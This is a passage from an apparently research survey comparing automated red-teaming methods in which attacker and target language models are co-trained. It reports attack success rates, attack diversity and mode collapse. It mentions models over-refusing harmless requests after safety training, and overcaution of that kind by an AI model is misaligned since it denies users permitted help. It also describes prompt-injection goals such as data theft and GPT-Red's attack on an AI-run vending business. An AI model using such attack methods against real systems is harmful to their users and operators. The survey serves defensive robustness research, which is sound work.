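| Self-RedTeam | At every training step | Harmful answers and mistaken refusals, plus keeping the original intent | The opposite score in the same game |
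| AdvGRPO | In blocks of 10 steps, alternating with the attacker | Graded scores for the answer and for the prompt | Harmless answers to attacks, helpful answers to ordinary requests |
| GPT-Red | In every iteration, along with the attacker | A valid attack that achieves its goal | Resisting the attack and finishing the user's task |

### Active Attacks: a new attacker for each round

Yun and colleagues' attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter GFlowNet that chooses its own subjects, like the one Lee and colleagues trained. After each round, the target writes a refusal to every saved attack, and the researchers fine-tune the target on those refusals. They then reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its memory of past attempts, so that it doesn't start the next round biased toward attacks that no longer work. At the end, they train a final attacker on the successful attacks from all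 rounds.

The Active Attacks paper compares its method with an ordinary GFlowNet given the same number of scored attempts. Against a target trained to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, Active Attacks still succeeded 31.28% of the time. Against a target trained to refuse Active Attacks' prompts, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time. The paper presents this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the ratio means little because the smaller figure is so close to zero. If the test used 1,024 prompts, as the training did, 0.07% is less than one success per run.

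The collected attacks were also useful for training other models. For each method, the table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B resisted a mixture of attacks from all the methods after training on the attacks that method had found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the training attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Prompting a model with five examples | 76.4% |
| REINFORCE | 71.8% |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 61.9% |
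| Active Attacks | 98.0% |

Training this model on attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet protected it less than training it on attacks from a model with no attack training. As in the Stable-GFlowNet tests, the attackers stayed fixed. Yun and colleagues also checked one retrained target on six general benchmarks and found no clear loss of ability. None of the six measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the protection may come from refusing too much.

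The researchers found that embedding distance could be high even when most attacks fell into a few categories of harm. They therefore used a classifier to assign each attack to a category, then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belonged to different categories. Active Attacks did better on this measure than the ordinary GFlowNet, and variety leveled off after five rounds. Like embedding distance, this measure doesn't identify attack strategies.

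Retraining the target added only 6% to the training time. The main comparison changes the target and restarts the attacker together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam starts from a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to stop refusing requests. The model acts as both the attacker, which rewrites a given prompt, and the target, which answers the rewritten prompt. Half of the original prompts are harmful. A judge labels whether the rewritten prompt and the answer are harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The target gains points for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful prompts, and the attacker loses as many points as the target gains. The attacker earns a separate reward if the rewritten prompt is still harmful or harmless, as the original was.

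Liu and colleagues base this design on a game-theoretic argument about Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its behavior alone. In the simplified game, the target can always refuse and earn zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still gave the target a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to it. No such prompt can therefore exist at equilibrium, so the target answers every prompt safely by the judge's standard.

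Training may never reach such a point, and the extra rewards mean the actual game isn't strictly zero-sum. Reaching it also wouldn't guarantee varied attacks, because once no prompt can beat the target, the attacker gains nothing by varying its prompts.

Averaged over eight runs in the experiments, attacks became more varied in wording and meaning when the target was trained alongside the attacker, and less varied when the target stayed fixed. Measured by embedding similarity, the co-trained attacker's output was 21.8% more diverse.

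Part of this difference may come from the attacks' subjects rather than their strategies, because the measure compares attacks written from many different prompts. The attacker trained against the fixed target increasingly ignored its prompts and often wrote about disinformation campaigns instead. Its output matched the original prompt's label, harmful or harmless, only about half the time, the same rate as if it had made everything harmful. Co-training may therefore have preserved variety partly by keeping the attacker on its assigned subjects.

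A changing target alone also wasn't enough to make the attacks varied. In the main version, the model reasons privately before each move. Without this reasoning, the co-trained attacker produced less varied attacks than any other attacker, including the one trained against a fixed target.

The table shows how the trained targets handled difficult prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. Some versions of the target also trained on ordinary chat examples.

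| Training | Harmful attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |
| Fixed set of attacks, with chat examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |

Self-play made the target more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The target trained against the least varied attacks had by far the lowest attack success rate, largely because it refused so much. A robust target is therefore weak evidence that the attacker produced varied attacks.

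With one model in both roles, the attacker also sometimes refused to write harmful attacks, apparently because the target's training affected the shared weights. Liu and colleagues regard this as a safety benefit, since the finished model is less likely to help someone attack other systems, but the refusals make the model less useful for red teaming.

### AdvGRPO: two models and a head start

AdvGRPO uses separate models, so the target's refusals can't spread to the attacker through shared weights. The main co-training experiments paired attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters with Qwen2.5 7B as the target. GPT-4.1 judged the target's answers on how well they matched the request (a), how harmful they were (c) and how detailed they were (d), each from 0 to 10. The main reward was

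R = a(c + d) / 200

A harmless answer can still score 0.5 if it is entirely on topic and detailed, so an attacker can earn some reward without finding a real weakness.

When both models started without attack or defense training, the target dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone first. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the finished target 21.8% of the time with this head start and 32.1% without it. Results without it also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points over three runs. Alternating between the two models after every step instead of every ten made almost no difference on this test, at 22.9%.

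The table compares co-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that users shared online, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | XSTest requests answered |
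|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGRPO beat Self-RedTeam on all three tests. AdvGame resisted more attacks but refused more of the harmless XSTest requests. The stronger attacker produced a more robust target, although each AdvGRPO result in this table comes from a single run.

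*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that GRPO tends to collapse attack diversity in co-training, but its diversity measurements come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. With ordinary training, the average embedding distance between eight attacks on the same request was 0.30. An entropy bonus raised it to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The comparison doesn't include an untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much diversity training removed.

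The evidence on co-training itself is indirect. The researchers suggest that a narrow range of attacks may explain why the target still failed on about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks after training. Their reward may have helped narrow the attacks, because part of it scores how closely the attacker follows the strategy in its instructions. Besides a reward based on strategy, they propose giving the attacker several sets of instructions.

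### GPT-Red: many targets at once

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. In each attempt, the program chooses a task, a target, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal such as leaking private data. Invalid attacks receive no reward.

Wallace and colleagues used several targets because they had seen collapse with only one. If the targets resist different kinds of attack, the attacker gains by probing each one for its weaknesses. RL-Hammer's joint reward instead favors attacks that work on both targets.

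To test the idea, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen targets, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and the researchers concluded that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. But attacks can also fail to transfer because of differences in wording, and the attacker may still have repeated almost the same attack against any one target. The targets were also frozen, so the test was about training against several targets rather than against one that changes.

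Other experiments used a changing target. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker switched to another. Early attacks were simple attempts to override instructions, while later ones were more elaborate, including one that imitated the target's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the target, old and new, so the two models weren't just cycling through the same attacks and defenses. Attackers trained against a fixed target did worse on unfamiliar targets and were more likely to collapse, although the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

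OpenAI states in its announcement that stronger targets force GPT-Red to find "stronger and more diverse attacks". The technical paper bases its claim about the finished attacker's diversity on "qualitative inspection", not on a measurement such as ADR. The paper adds that examples or general advice can steer GPT-Red toward particular strategies, which gives users another way to vary the attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI won't release the model, so outsiders can't measure the variety themselves.

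The evidence of success is much stronger. GPT-Red beat human testers in the replica contest described earlier, and it also broke into a working vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It lowered a price, ordered an expensive item to sell cheaply and canceled another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 without attack training matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but fell behind on the harder ones.

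The contest gave GPT-Red its scenarios and goals, so it tested how well the model writes attacks, not whether it can generate new scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. They also acknowledge that it has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content.

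GPT-5.6's robustness after training on GPT-Red's attacks depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded (Sol version) |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the replica contest | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the original contest | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks held out of training | Resisted in just over 50% to 89% of cases |

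The last row is the most relevant to coverage, because its attacks and settings weren't in GPT-5.6's training. The curriculum-trained attacker described earlier also broke two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. GPT-Red's attacks therefore left weaknesses that another attacker could find, although that attacker's tasks also differed from OpenAI's.

### Why the findings conflict

Self-RedTeam's attacks grew more varied during co-training, while Tava's grew less varied. In Tava's direct comparison, updating the target delayed this loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

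Stronger target updates could explain the difference. Each of Tava's updates used at most 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless prompts, whereas Active Attacks fine-tuned the target on every saved attack and Self-RedTeam updated all of its model's weights at every step. But AdvGRPO also changed its target substantially, cutting the success of WildJailbreak attacks from 85.9% to 21.2%, and still concluded that its attacker was narrow. Measuring attack variety in those co-training runs would test this explanation better.

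The number of targets may explain why OpenAI saw less collapse with GPT-Red than in its preliminary runs. It can't explain Self-RedTeam's result, because that attacker faced only one target at a time.

The choice of measure probably explains more of the conflict. ADR compares attacks on the same request, while Self-RedTeam measures diversity across many requests and Active Attacks measures it across kinds of harm. An attacker can score well on the last two measures by covering many subjects, even if its attacks on each subject become more alike. This can't be the whole explanation either, because attacks on different requests also became more similar in Tava's co-training run. Self-RedTeam's private reasoning and its reward for keeping the original intent may explain why its result differed.

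The studies also differ in whether they measure one attacker or all the attacks collected over time. Suppose there are five strategies and five rounds of training. In each round, the attacker uses one strategy 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other four, and its main strategy is different every round. Two attacks from the same round have a 19% chance of using different strategies, compared with 80% for two attacks from the combined collection. The developer can therefore train the target on varied attacks even though each attacker has collapsed.

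Co-training can therefore help a developer even if it doesn't prevent mode collapse. The reward still favors whatever works best against the current target, so the attacker can narrow again after every update. A reward for new strategies would also counter this narrowing between updates. Without one, the collection of attacks stays varied only if each change in the target leads the attacker to a different strategy. Active Attacks makes this easier by restarting the attacker, because an attacker that keeps its weights may produce other strategies too rarely to find one that works.
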